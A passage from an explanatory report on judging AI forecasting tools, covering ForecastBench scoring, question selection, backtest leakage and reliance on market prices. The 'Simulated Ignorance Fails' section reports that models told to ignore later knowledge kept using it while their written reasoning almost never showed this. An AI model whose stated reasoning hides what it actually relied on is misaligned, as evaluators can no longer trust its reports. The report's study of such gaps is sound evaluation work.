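| Score on its own 100 questions | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Gap to BLF on the same questions | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| Gap to the crowd forecast on the same questions | −1.9 | −0.6 |

Foresight looks better on the plain score and against the crowd, but Grok looks better against BLF. Of the four gaps, only the one between Foresight and BLF is statistically significant, so the table doesn't show which system is better. It does show why a maker that reports a margin should also say which rival its system was compared with.

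### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench began with plain Brier scores. Bastani and colleagues explain that these worked while everyone answered the same questions, and stopped working once the benchmark had to compare models released months apart. It now uses

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

Murphy notes that the adjustment preserves the incentive for honesty. The remaining problem is how to measure difficulty, which ForecastBench does in two ways.

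For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model with two-way fixed effects. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, and estimates all of these numbers together. Suppose tool A scores 0.04 on one set of questions, tool B scores 0.17 on another, and a third tool answers both sets, scoring 0.05 on A's and 0.20 on B's. The adjustment would rank B first despite its worse raw score, because B beat the third tool by 0.03 and A beat it by only 0.01.

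Such a comparison depends on the forecasters that link the two sets of questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues describe their relative performance as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and announces a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

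The method also assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone. The Institute thinks language models may have an advantage over people on dataset questions, because these involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. If that advantage is larger on some questions than on others, a single difficulty number can't be right for both people and language models. Almost all the entries are from AI systems, so the difficulty estimates mostly reflect what is hard for AI.

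For market questions, the method depends on the leaderboard. The baseline board, for models without tools, uses two-way fixed effects again. The tournament board, which allows search and other aids, measures a question's difficulty by the Brier score of the crowd forecast on the day forecasts were due. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.07 better than the crowd. If the crowd had said 90%, the difficulty would have been 0.01, and the same forecast would have been 0.08 worse than the crowd.

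This second method needs no linking forecasters, and a question's difficulty stays fixed once the outcome is known. *The copier line* compared the published difficulty values over five days in August 2026. None of the values for the 2,987 market questions had changed on the tournament board, but all had changed on the baseline board, where new results alter the estimates.

The adjustment isn't perfectly fair, because a forecaster's margin over the crowd differs between hard and easy questions. According to *The copier line*, when the crowd's Brier score on a question is 0.10 worse, the average entrant's is only about 0.07 worse, so entrants look better on questions that the crowd got badly wrong. The average entrant's margin differs by 0.035 between questions where the crowd was nearly certain and those where it was close to 50%, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the crowd.

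The bias is smaller for strong forecasters. Among the 90 entries that matched or beat the crowd, the difference is 0.013, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score by only 0.0006. A tool with a more lopsided set of questions could gain or lose more.

The Institute tested its adjustment in a simulation, described in a methodology paper by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger. In a simulation, researchers know how skilled each artificial forecaster is, so they can check whether a score ranks them correctly. The measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. *The copier line* gives the results:

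| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

This is a good reason to prefer the adjusted score to the plain one when forecasters answer different questions. The gap between 0.91 and 0.81 is weaker evidence, since it depends on how closely the simulated questions and forecasters resemble real ones. The scenarios did cover the weakness described above by including questions whose difficulty for the crowd differed from their difficulty for the forecasters.

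### Why the superforecasters' index fell

On ForecastBench's Brier Index, the superforecasters' figure for market questions in August 2026 was 75.6, and *The copier line* shows how to reproduce it:

1. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the crowd forecast had 0.1003. The difference is −0.0173.
2. The average difficulty of all market questions in the pool was 0.0769. Adding it gives a rescaled score of 0.0596. This step keeps a forecaster who always says 50% at 0.25, and therefore at an index of 50.
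3. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, and (1 − 0.244) × 100 = 75.6.

Kučinskas and colleagues caution that such an index is not a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster would get the same 75.6 by assigning a probability of 75.6% to every event that happened and 24.4% to every event that didn't.

In April, the superforecasters' index had been 80.3. Their forecasts all dated from July 2024, so only the number added in the second step had changed:

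| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the crowd's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Rescaled score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

As more questions resolved, the crowd's average error over the whole pool rose by 37%. This lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points, although they had not answered any of the new questions. It also shrank the gaps between forecasters on the index. The superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the crowd equaled 4.0 index points in April and 3.3 in August.

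Index values from different dates therefore shouldn't be compared. In April, Good Judgment correctly quoted the superforecasters' 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI. By August, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6. Comparing that with the superforecasters' April score would put them 3.7 points ahead, but on the August leaderboard they were one point behind. *The copier line* recommends quoting the difference from the crowd, −0.0173, which doesn't change with the question pool.

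The superforecasters' overall score for the same set of forecasts has also changed. Karger and colleagues originally reported a Brier score of 0.096. Bastani and colleagues gave an adjusted score of 0.081 in autumn 2025, and Kučinskas and colleagues gave 0.086 in March 2026. The invented tool's 0.09 is better than the first of these scores and worse than the other two. To find out whether the tool is better than the superforecasters, its maker would have to run it on questions that the superforecasters, or forecasters who can link the two sets of questions, have also answered.

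## Choosing the questions and reporting every forecast

The maker of the hypothetical tool could reach a Brier score of 0.09 just by choosing what to be scored on. It could write questions about subjects the tool handles well, have the tool answer them late, let it skip the hard ones, and discard the forecasts that failed. The arithmetic on the remaining 300 questions would still be correct, even though the tool would be no better.

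### Who writes the questions, and when

A developer that writes its own questions can unintentionally make its tool look better than it is by asking about whatever the tool was built for. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows how much the mix of questions can affect the result. In spring 2026, a team of ten leading bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the human Pros. The bots were 3.47 points ahead on numeric questions and 5.02 points behind on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, but a developer that published only the numeric results could truthfully say that the bots beat the Pros.

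When an outsider writes the questions, the tool's maker can't choose them. When Metaculus announced its bot tournaments in 2024, it planned to take questions from its human tournaments and regular feed, alter some existing questions, and add questions about easily checked figures such as US economic statistics. ForecastBench automates nearly the whole process. Karger and colleagues describe a program that favours markets with active trading, and a language model that sorts the questions by subject and discards poor ones. The program then draws the same number of questions from each of nine sources, spread as evenly as it can across subjects.

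Questions written after the events can give away their answers, which is a problem for backtests. A tool's maker can also cheat before the outcomes are known, by writing 600 questions, running the tool on all of them, and keeping the 300 that got the most confident forecasts. ForecastBench prevents this by drawing each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and showing it to AI developers only on the final day. Developers can still prepare for the dataset questions, because the templates and data sources are public. Good Judgment objects that AI teams in 2026 know what kinds of questions to expect, while the superforecasters did not when they answered in 2024.

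### When the forecast is taken

A late forecast can score well without any foresight. Take the question of whether a share index will end a 30-day period higher than it began, and a tool that knows only the index's current level and how much it usually moves in a day. Assume that the daily moves are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If t is the fraction of the period that has passed, the tool's expected Brier score is

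1/4 − arcsin(t)/(2π).

This is p(1 − p) averaged over all the levels the index might have reached by then, where p is the probability of a rise given that level.

| Days left | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.250 |
| 15 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.041 |

The tool cannot predict any move of the index. Its score improves because an index that is well up five days before the deadline will probably stay up. If the tool answered between four and five days before the deadline, it would match the maker's score of 0.09.

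The remedy is to score everyone's forecast as of the same moment. During each week's run in spring 2026, Metaculus launched a question every two hours, day and night, kept it open to bots for 90 minutes, and scored the forecast that stood when it closed. The Pros had three days for each question, but their window closed at the same time as the bots'.

Forecasts made by a common deadline may still look only a short way ahead. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. In July 2024, the superforecasters forecast each dataset question at eight horizons. Only the five horizons of a year or less had passed by December 2026, and the three-year forecasts come due in July 2027. A buyer who wants help with a ten-year investment can't yet learn from this record whether any person or machine forecasts well that far ahead.

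### Skipping hard questions and deleting bad forecasts

Suppose somebody puts 400 questions to the invented tool. On 300 of them it says 10% or 90% and is on the right side nine times in ten. On the other 100 it has no idea and says 50%. Its mean Brier score is

(300 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.25) / 400 = 0.13.

If the maker lets the tool skip those 100 questions, the score becomes 0.09, although the tool is no better at forecasting. Skipping questions isn't dishonest in itself, and a tool that does so when it has no useful information may be more useful than one that guesses, as long as the buyer knows that it answered only three quarters of the questions.

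Deleting forecasts after the outcome does more damage, because the maker can pick out the failures. Suppose the tool gives a probability of 10% or 90% on each of 338 questions and is on the wrong side 68 times, twice as often as its probabilities imply. Its true score is 0.171. If the maker deletes 38 of the 68 misses, the remaining 300 forecasts include 30 misses, which gives a score of 0.09 and perfect calibration. Deleting one forecast in nine has nearly halved the score and hidden the tool's overconfidence.

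Some gaps in a forecasting record are unintentional. Metaculus reports that bots missed questions because of service outages and badly formatted answers, and that its own bots forecast on an average of 307 of the 327 questions. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's allowed range, so the bots' worst numeric forecasts aren't scored, though nobody designed the rule to help them.

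According to *The copier line*, a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on ForecastBench's leaderboard, and the software fills in any missing forecast with 50%, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability and reports it never expects to score worse than that, so she can't expect to gain by skipping a question. The abstaining tool's score would return to 0.13, and its 75% coverage would keep it off the leaderboard.

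Under the benchmark's original, more lenient rule, Karger and colleagues filled in missing forecasts on market questions with the crowd forecast from the due date, so that no one would gain an advantage by collecting prices from the market websites. They acknowledged that some people might find this too generous. A tool that forecast worse than the crowd could have improved its score by leaving every market question blank.

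Filling gaps with 50% doesn't fully correct the score when bad forecasts have been deleted. If an evaluator replaced the 38 deleted misses with 50% forecasts, the tool's score would rise only to 0.108, still far below the true 0.171, because each of the original forecasts scored 0.81. The rule works only if nobody can withdraw a forecast once the answer is known.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a skipped question counts as zero, which is also what an average forecaster scores. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch answered 51 questions and winstonBot answered 137. Both would have placed in the top five by average score, but they finished 41st and 21st. To match the winner's total of 5,442 points, futuresearch would have had to average about 107 points per question, while the winner averaged 19. Metaculus explains that bots with few forecasts may have been lucky,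 and that the sum encourages bots to answer more questions.

The sum rewards answering more questions as well as forecasting skill. Two bots from Preseen averaged 18.26 and 18.25 but finished fifth and second because the first had answered fewer questions. A strong tool that enters in the last month will rank below a mediocre one that ran all season. The sum also doesn't stop a weak bot from skipping questions on which it is likely to do worse than average, since a skipped question scores zero and a below-average forecast scores less than zero. A buyer should therefore look at the average score and the number of questions answered, as well as the rank.

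### Which subjects the questions cover

Even if a maker answers every question in someone else's set, the set may favour some subjects. Paleka and colleagues reproduce an early count of ForecastBench's question bank, in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. Sports made up 468 of the 914 questions from Polymarket. Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today.

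The bank is more uneven than the sets that forecasters receive, because the software draws equally from each source. It is meant to give DBnomics, the smallest of the five data sources, as many places in a set as ACLED, even though DBnomics had only 52 questions in that count, all about the environment and energy.

The market questions also include many near-certainties. *The copier line* finds that the crowd forecast is within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of them. When the more likely outcome happens on such a question, the crowd's Brier score is at most 0.0025, so a tool can't beat the crowd by more than that, but it can lose by much more if its forecast is too close to 50%. These questions mostly test whether a tool can recognise that a matter is nearly settled.

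In Metaculus' spring tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved "no", about the same share as on the main site. A forecaster who gave "yes" a 33% chance every time would score 0.22 on such a set, but 0.34 on a set where 67% of the answers were "yes". A buyer can't assume that the tool will do as well on her questions as it did on the test if hers have a different balance of answers.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, argues in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that questions should come from decision-makers, because otherwise forecasting risks becoming "a parlor game". Two of ForecastBench's market questions asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these "dataset questions in market clothing", since sports databases and climate records can settle them. *AIA Forecaster*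 (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, makes a similar point about questions on chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in Metaculus' tournaments.

Part of this complaint is weak, since official records also settle elections, and that doesn't make them easy to predict. The objection about relevance is harder to answer, because a company deciding whether to build a factory abroad learns little from a tool's record on chess ratings. Good Judgment adds that most of its clients need more than a yes/no probability, and that no benchmark tests the earlier work of deciding which questions to ask.

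Software can supply hundreds of questions every two weeks with little human work, and a large number of questions makes luck less important. Using the same rule to choose questions for every tool also keeps the selection neutral. A template tied to a data series leaves less room for argument about the outcome, whereas Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions. Good Judgment's trials are a reason to prefer templates to questions written freely by AI, because the language models wrote ambiguous criteria and assumed there was data that didn't exist.

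Neither kind of question can replace the other. Automatic questions are better for comparing tools fairly and with little effort, but they can't show how a tool will do on a client's problems. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

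Good Judgment proposes a continuing competition on topics that public and private decision-makers nominate. It would use several question formats and show all forecasts on an open dashboard. A buyer could run a small version herself by collecting the questions her staff asked last month, giving each one a deadline and resolution criteria, and requiring the tool to answer all of them.

### Registering forecasts before the outcome

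An outsider can enforce a coverage rule only if she knows which forecasts exist. The best protection against a maker that alters its own record is a public register, a dated list of every question and forecast, which a third party holds before the outcomes are known.

ForecastBench works as such a register. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, it publishes a developer's forecasts one day after submission, begins scoring them after 14 days, and adds the model to the main leaderboard after 50. Because the forecasts are public before anyone can score them, a developer can't quietly remove the bad ones. Outsiders can also redo the calculations. The analysis in *The copier line* used 2,065 published files, with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions.

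Asking many questions makes it harder for a developer to pass off human forecasts as a tool's. Karger and colleagues originally set 1,000 questions so that nobody could practically answer them by hand in 24 hours.

A register of forecasts is also useful without a leaderboard. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts and explanations from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, three companies that build AI forecasters. Readers can see which questions changed after the companies made their forecasts. The companies didn't all answer the same questions or forecast on the same dates, so a fair comparison would have to use questions they all answered at about the same time.

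Some makers want to keep their forecasts secret until the outcome, perhaps because clients pay for them. They can still prove the date by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file:

1. The maker puts all its questions, probabilities and dates into one file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The designers' aim was that any change to the file would give a different result, and that nobody could construct a second file with the same one.
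3. It publishes the 64 characters somewhere with a date that it can't alter, such as a newspaper.
4. After the outcomes are known, it releases the file. Anyone can hash it again and compare the results.

The random string stops people from guessing the file's contents. Without it, someone who knew everything in the file except one whole-number percentage could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched.

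A matching hash proves that the file existed in exactly that form when the maker published the hash, but not that the maker had no other files. For each of 300 questions, a maker could publish two hashes, one of a file with a forecast of 10% and one of a file with a forecast of 90%. Later it could reveal only the file that was closer to the outcome. Every forecast it revealed would have a genuine date, and its Brier score would be 0.01, even if it had no tool.

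To rule this out, the maker has to announce in advance how many hashes it will publish and which questions they cover, then reveal the forecast behind every hash. Depositing readable forecasts with a third party is simpler, but it still leaves room for selection if the third party allows anonymous entries. ForecastBench's leaderboard has anonymous teams, which readers see only if they click a button. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that one of these teams had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. A team can enter anonymously and identify itself only if it does well. Readers can see all the forecasts but can't tell how many entries came from the same company.

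A buyer who knows how many forecasts were registered can work out how much the missing ones could change the score. Suppose the register holds 338 forecasts by the invented tool and the maker shows her 300, with a mean score of 0.09. If all 38 missing forecasts were perfect, the mean for all 338 is 0.080. If they were all as wrong as possible, it is 0.192. Without a register, she doesn't know how many forecasts are missing, so she can't calculate either limit.

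## Checking that past-event tests do not contain the answers

The answer can't leak into a forecast registered before the outcome, but a developer who wants to know whether a new prompt helps could wait months for live results. A backtest, which uses past events, gives her a score within hours. The invented tool's maker could have got its 0.09 from a backtest. That score would mean little if the answers had reached the tool through the questions, its search results or its model's training data.

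### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can reveal an answer by including only questions that have already been resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. It must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. They also cite a real question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who sees the question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no.

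Published tests contain similar questions. One dataset from 2024 has only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have confirmed a "no" by January 2024, so the question's inclusion reveals that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset, and at least 10% of another, needed no real forecasting because the answers could be deduced this way. Such leakage has a limited effect on scores. If 30 of the invented tool's 300 questions gave away their answers and the tool scored a perfect 0 on them, its score on the other 270 would be 0.10, compared with 0.09 overall. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that she could have resolved by the date of the test, whatever the answer.

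Questions written after the event are harder to fix. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so questions based on their articles lean towards events that occurred. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that set's yes/no questions right using such shortcuts, although the set included altered questions with the opposite answers.

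### Search results from after the cut-off

Most forecasting tools search the web, and developers often rely on a search engine's date filter to keep newer pages out of a backtest. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the filter's cutoff to the day each question opened, fetched up to about 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate each page for information from after that day.

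| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with newer information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave or strongly implied the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

The newer information entered in several ways. The publisher of a 2017 missile database had kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article contained no newer information itself, but a list of related stories beside it included a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A page with a 2020 date stamp included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking date stamps would not have caught it. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which made it almost certain that the answer to a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024 was no.

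To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 when it saw only clean pages, hardly better than saying 50% every time, and 0.108 when it saw only pages with strong leaks. These questions are the worst cases. In a real backtest, leaks would be mixed with many clean pages, so the average effect is probably smaller. Still, a few leaked pages brought a forecaster with almost no skill on these questions close to the invented tool's score of 0.09.

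Even old pages can leak information about later events, because a search engine ranks them using what is known today. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got a prominent result about the Electoral College, although the date became widely known in US politics only in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Deleting pages that contain newer information doesn't help, because these pages contain none. A developer could use an older ranking method or simple word-matching, but the search results would be worse.

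### Knowledge the model should not have

A model may have learned the outcomes in training, which Xu and colleagues call parametric leakage. To prevent this, developers choose questions that resolved after the model's stated cut-off date. But Paleka and colleagues point out that companies publish this date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it didn't identify a meeting. After they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

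The model's release date is a safer limit, but a company can still add newer facts through the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic's Claude had a knowledge cut-off of November 2024, but its instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They then compared the models' scores on questions that resolved before every model's training cut-off with scores on questions that resolved after every cut-off. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later facts, so a developer who read it would have seen little sign of a problem.

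### The claims of 2024 and the AIA Forecaster

In September 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system, built on GPT-4o, scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd forecast (lower is better). Critics objected that the system had scored 0.0999 before a statistical correction, which the crowd forecast didn't get. They also found that GPT-4o's training had covered Mike Johnson's election as speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of one of the questions. Danny Halawi, the lead author of another 2024 forecasting paper, ran the same code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. On these, the system did much worse than the crowd, scoring 0.195 against 0.141.

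The next prominent claim came with much better checks. In November 2025, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater reported that their *AIA Forecaster* had scored 0.1076 on ForecastBench questions from July 2024, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so they claimed only that it had matched them. The superforecasters had made their forecasts at the time, but the AI made its forecasts later, using search tools that were meant to exclude anything newer than July 2024. When the researchers queried one of these tools about the fashion company Tapestry's shares, it returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

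The researchers had a language model flag suspicious search results and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained leaked information. They then measured how the leaks affected the score of a version of the system without its final correction steps. Removing everything the model had flagged changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166.

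These changes are too small to overturn the result, but the judge had missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample. Even a low leak rate per search result can affect many questions, because the system runs ten agents on each one. If each agent made five searches and 1.65% of the results leaked at random, 56% of the questions would have at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share.

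In a further backtest by the same team, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, the system seemed to beat the market price on a separate set of 1,610 questions, by 0.108 to 0.111. The researchers called this result "a mirage" because they found that 17% of the system's news queries had returned leaked information, which affected 57% of the questions.

A live test in August 2025 also compared the system with market prices on 64 markets that closed within 11 days. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. No answers could have leaked, but 64 questions were too few to show which forecast better, and no superforecasters took part. The claim to match superforecasters therefore rested on the backtest. Live tests began to support similar claims only in 2026, for newer systems.

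### Why scores before and after the cut-off are not enough

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the evaluator suspects it has memorised some answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can't isolate leakage. Stadie also helped develop the AIA Forecaster.

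Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on ForecastBench market questions, using for each model only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cut-off, so none of the models could have memorised the outcomes. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's Brier score with the crowd's in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have wrongly reported leakage in all four.

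The likely reason is that a model has more information about the period around its cut-off. If its training data end in December, they describe in detail how things stood just before January's events, but they are out of date by the summer. The model can therefore forecast January's events better without having seen any outcomes. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over the same months, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to 0.017 or less and none was significant. Fresher background information may also explain part of the gap that Li and colleagues found.

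Equal scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. For questions from before the cut-off, the measured error is the error the model would have had without leakage, minus any reduction from leakage. A score of 0.09 could mean an error of 0.09 with no leakage, or an error of 0.20 that leakage reduced by 0.11. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator can't distinguish these cases from forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions there are.

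### How a partial leak inflates a score

A model can gain a lot from leakage without having memorised the answer. Suppose leaked information moves its forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest forecast to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original error, and squaring it gives a Brier score of (1 − w)² times the honest one. The leak has therefore removed this share of the honest score:

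1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5) removes 75% of its error score. For example, a model that would have given 40% to an event that happened would have scored 0.36 without the leak. With the leak, it gives 70% and scores 0.09, a drop of 0.27. A leak that moves the forecast 30% of the way (w = 0.3) removes 51% of the score. If leaks had moved every one of the invented tool's forecasts that far, its score without them would have been 0.18.

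The formula also shows that leaks improve the score most where the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. If the tool would have given 95% to an event that happened, knowing the answer improves its score by only 0.0025. An evaluator can therefore learn little from an average leakage rate, such as the AIA Forecaster's 1.65%, without also knowing which questions leaked.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking answers into a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same filler text and on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for the first copy but omitted them for the second. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64. The first copy had no advantage on questions without documents, an advantage of about 0.01 with one document, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents,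 its advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. The formula broadly matched this pattern but overstated the gain on the hardest questions.

### Two ways to measure leakage

An evaluator cannot tell leakage from fresher knowledge by scores alone. Zhang and Stadie propose two other options, the first of which is to look for a sudden jump in error at a known cut-off date. A model's memory of outcomes stops at that date, while its background knowledge goes out of date gradually. With the planted leaks, error jumped by 0.052 in the contaminated copy and by 0.012, within the margin of error, in the clean one.

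The jump overstated the true gain, which averaged 0.024 per question. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The contaminated copy started to lean towards "no" on all questions, which worsened its scores after the cut-off and made the jump larger.

Among commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found one such jump in forecasting, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off. They compared its backtested forecasts with live forecasts from two older OpenAI models and found a jump of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cut-off, and a comparison with two models from other companies gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination at that date, not as an accusation against OpenAI.

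The other option is to compare the tool with a clean control, a second model that can't have memorised the outcomes but whose scores change with a question's age in the same way. Suppose the invented tool scores 0.05 better on questions from before its cut-off than on later ones, and the control scores 0.02 better. Fresher knowledge explains 0.02 of the tool's advantage, and the remaining 0.03 is attributed to leakage. Adding that 0.03 to a backtest score of 0.09 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.12.

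Zhang and Stadie applied this method to five models that had all scored better on questions from before July 2025. With GPT-5 as the control, none showed significant leakage. But the method could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least roughly 0.05 to 0.10, and the upper end of that range exceeds the invented tool's score. Using the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control instead raised one model's estimated leakage from 0.020 to 0.055, because a weak control gains too little from fresh knowledge and the difference then looks like leakage.

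### Backtests on a frozen copy of the web

Those methods measure what a model remembers, but leaks through search need a different remedy. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest in which agents can search and read only saved web pages. The FutureSearch team used 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. It had saved about 10,000 pages for each question when the question was new, roughly 16 million documents in all.

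Publishers can't update a stored page or add newer headlines beside it. The questions were written before the outcomes, so nobody could base them on news of what had happened. The test can also be repeated. Two runs of an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.130, and Liptay and colleagues say the test can detect differences as small as 0.004. A live test can't be repeated like this, because new information keeps appearing.

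The frozen copy does not limit what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cut-off of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, so the questions are no longer a reliable test for models that new. The ranking of search results may also still reveal later events. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch's earlier version of the test ordered the stored pages using today's Google results. The copy can also make a tool look worse than it is if a page the tool needed was never saved.

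### The weight of a backtest beside a live test

A backtest is most useful for choosing between versions of a tool. Some leakage does little harm if it helps every version equally, but it may help some more than others. In the AIA Forecaster's tests, gpt-oss-120b made better use of the leaks than the other models did, and a developer who trusted the scores would have chosen it for that reason.

For a buyer, a backtest comes close to a live test if the questions were written before the outcomes, the tool could search only pages saved at the time, and the model was released before the questions opened. Even then, a maker can run fifty versions on the same old questions and publish the best score. If the search relied on a date filter, the buyer should assume the tool's real accuracy is worse than its score. Zhang and Stadie, who worked on adjusting backtests, still recommend live tests when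 it is possible to wait for the outcomes.

The buyer should therefore ask the invented tool's maker for separate scores on backtested and live questions. Suppose 240 of the 300 questions were backtested, with a mean score of 0.0775, and 60 were live, with a mean of 0.14. The overall mean is then 0.09. The live questions may have been harder, which she can check by comparing both scores with the crowd forecasts on the same questions. If difficulty doesn't explain the difference, 0.14 is the better guide to what she is buying, even though it rests on only 60 questions. Backtesting another thousand questions wouldn't settle the matter, because the same leaks could improve those scores too.

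## Separating the tool's own information from the crowd's

In a live test, a tool can't look up the outcome, but the crowd forecast is usually public before the tool answers. If people are already betting on a question, the tool can report the market price as its own probability and score about as well as the market without any insight into the event. The invented tool could have scored 0.09 this way.

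### How much of a score the price can supply

In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came close to copying the crowd's forecasts. ForecastBench had included the freeze value, a crowd forecast about ten days old, in the model's prompt for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these values at 0.994, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 also ranked first among AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

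A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster's estimates should often be close to a good market's prices. *The copier line* reports that an anonymous ForecastBench entry called red-lizard came within half a point of the market price on 67% of its questions. Half of all market questions are priced near 0% or 100%, and two independent forecasters could easily come that close on those. Red-lizard's makers haven't published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it read the price.

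ForecastBench provides better evidence by running its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price (the "freeze value") in the prompt and once without. *The copier line* compares 30 such pairs. Including the price improved the score in 29 of them, with a median gain of 15.66 points on the Brier Index, where an uninformed guess scores 50. The median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions came from the crowd.

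The Bridgewater team behind the *AIA Forecaster* also varied whether its system could search the web, using past ForecastBench market questions. These are the Brier scores:

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

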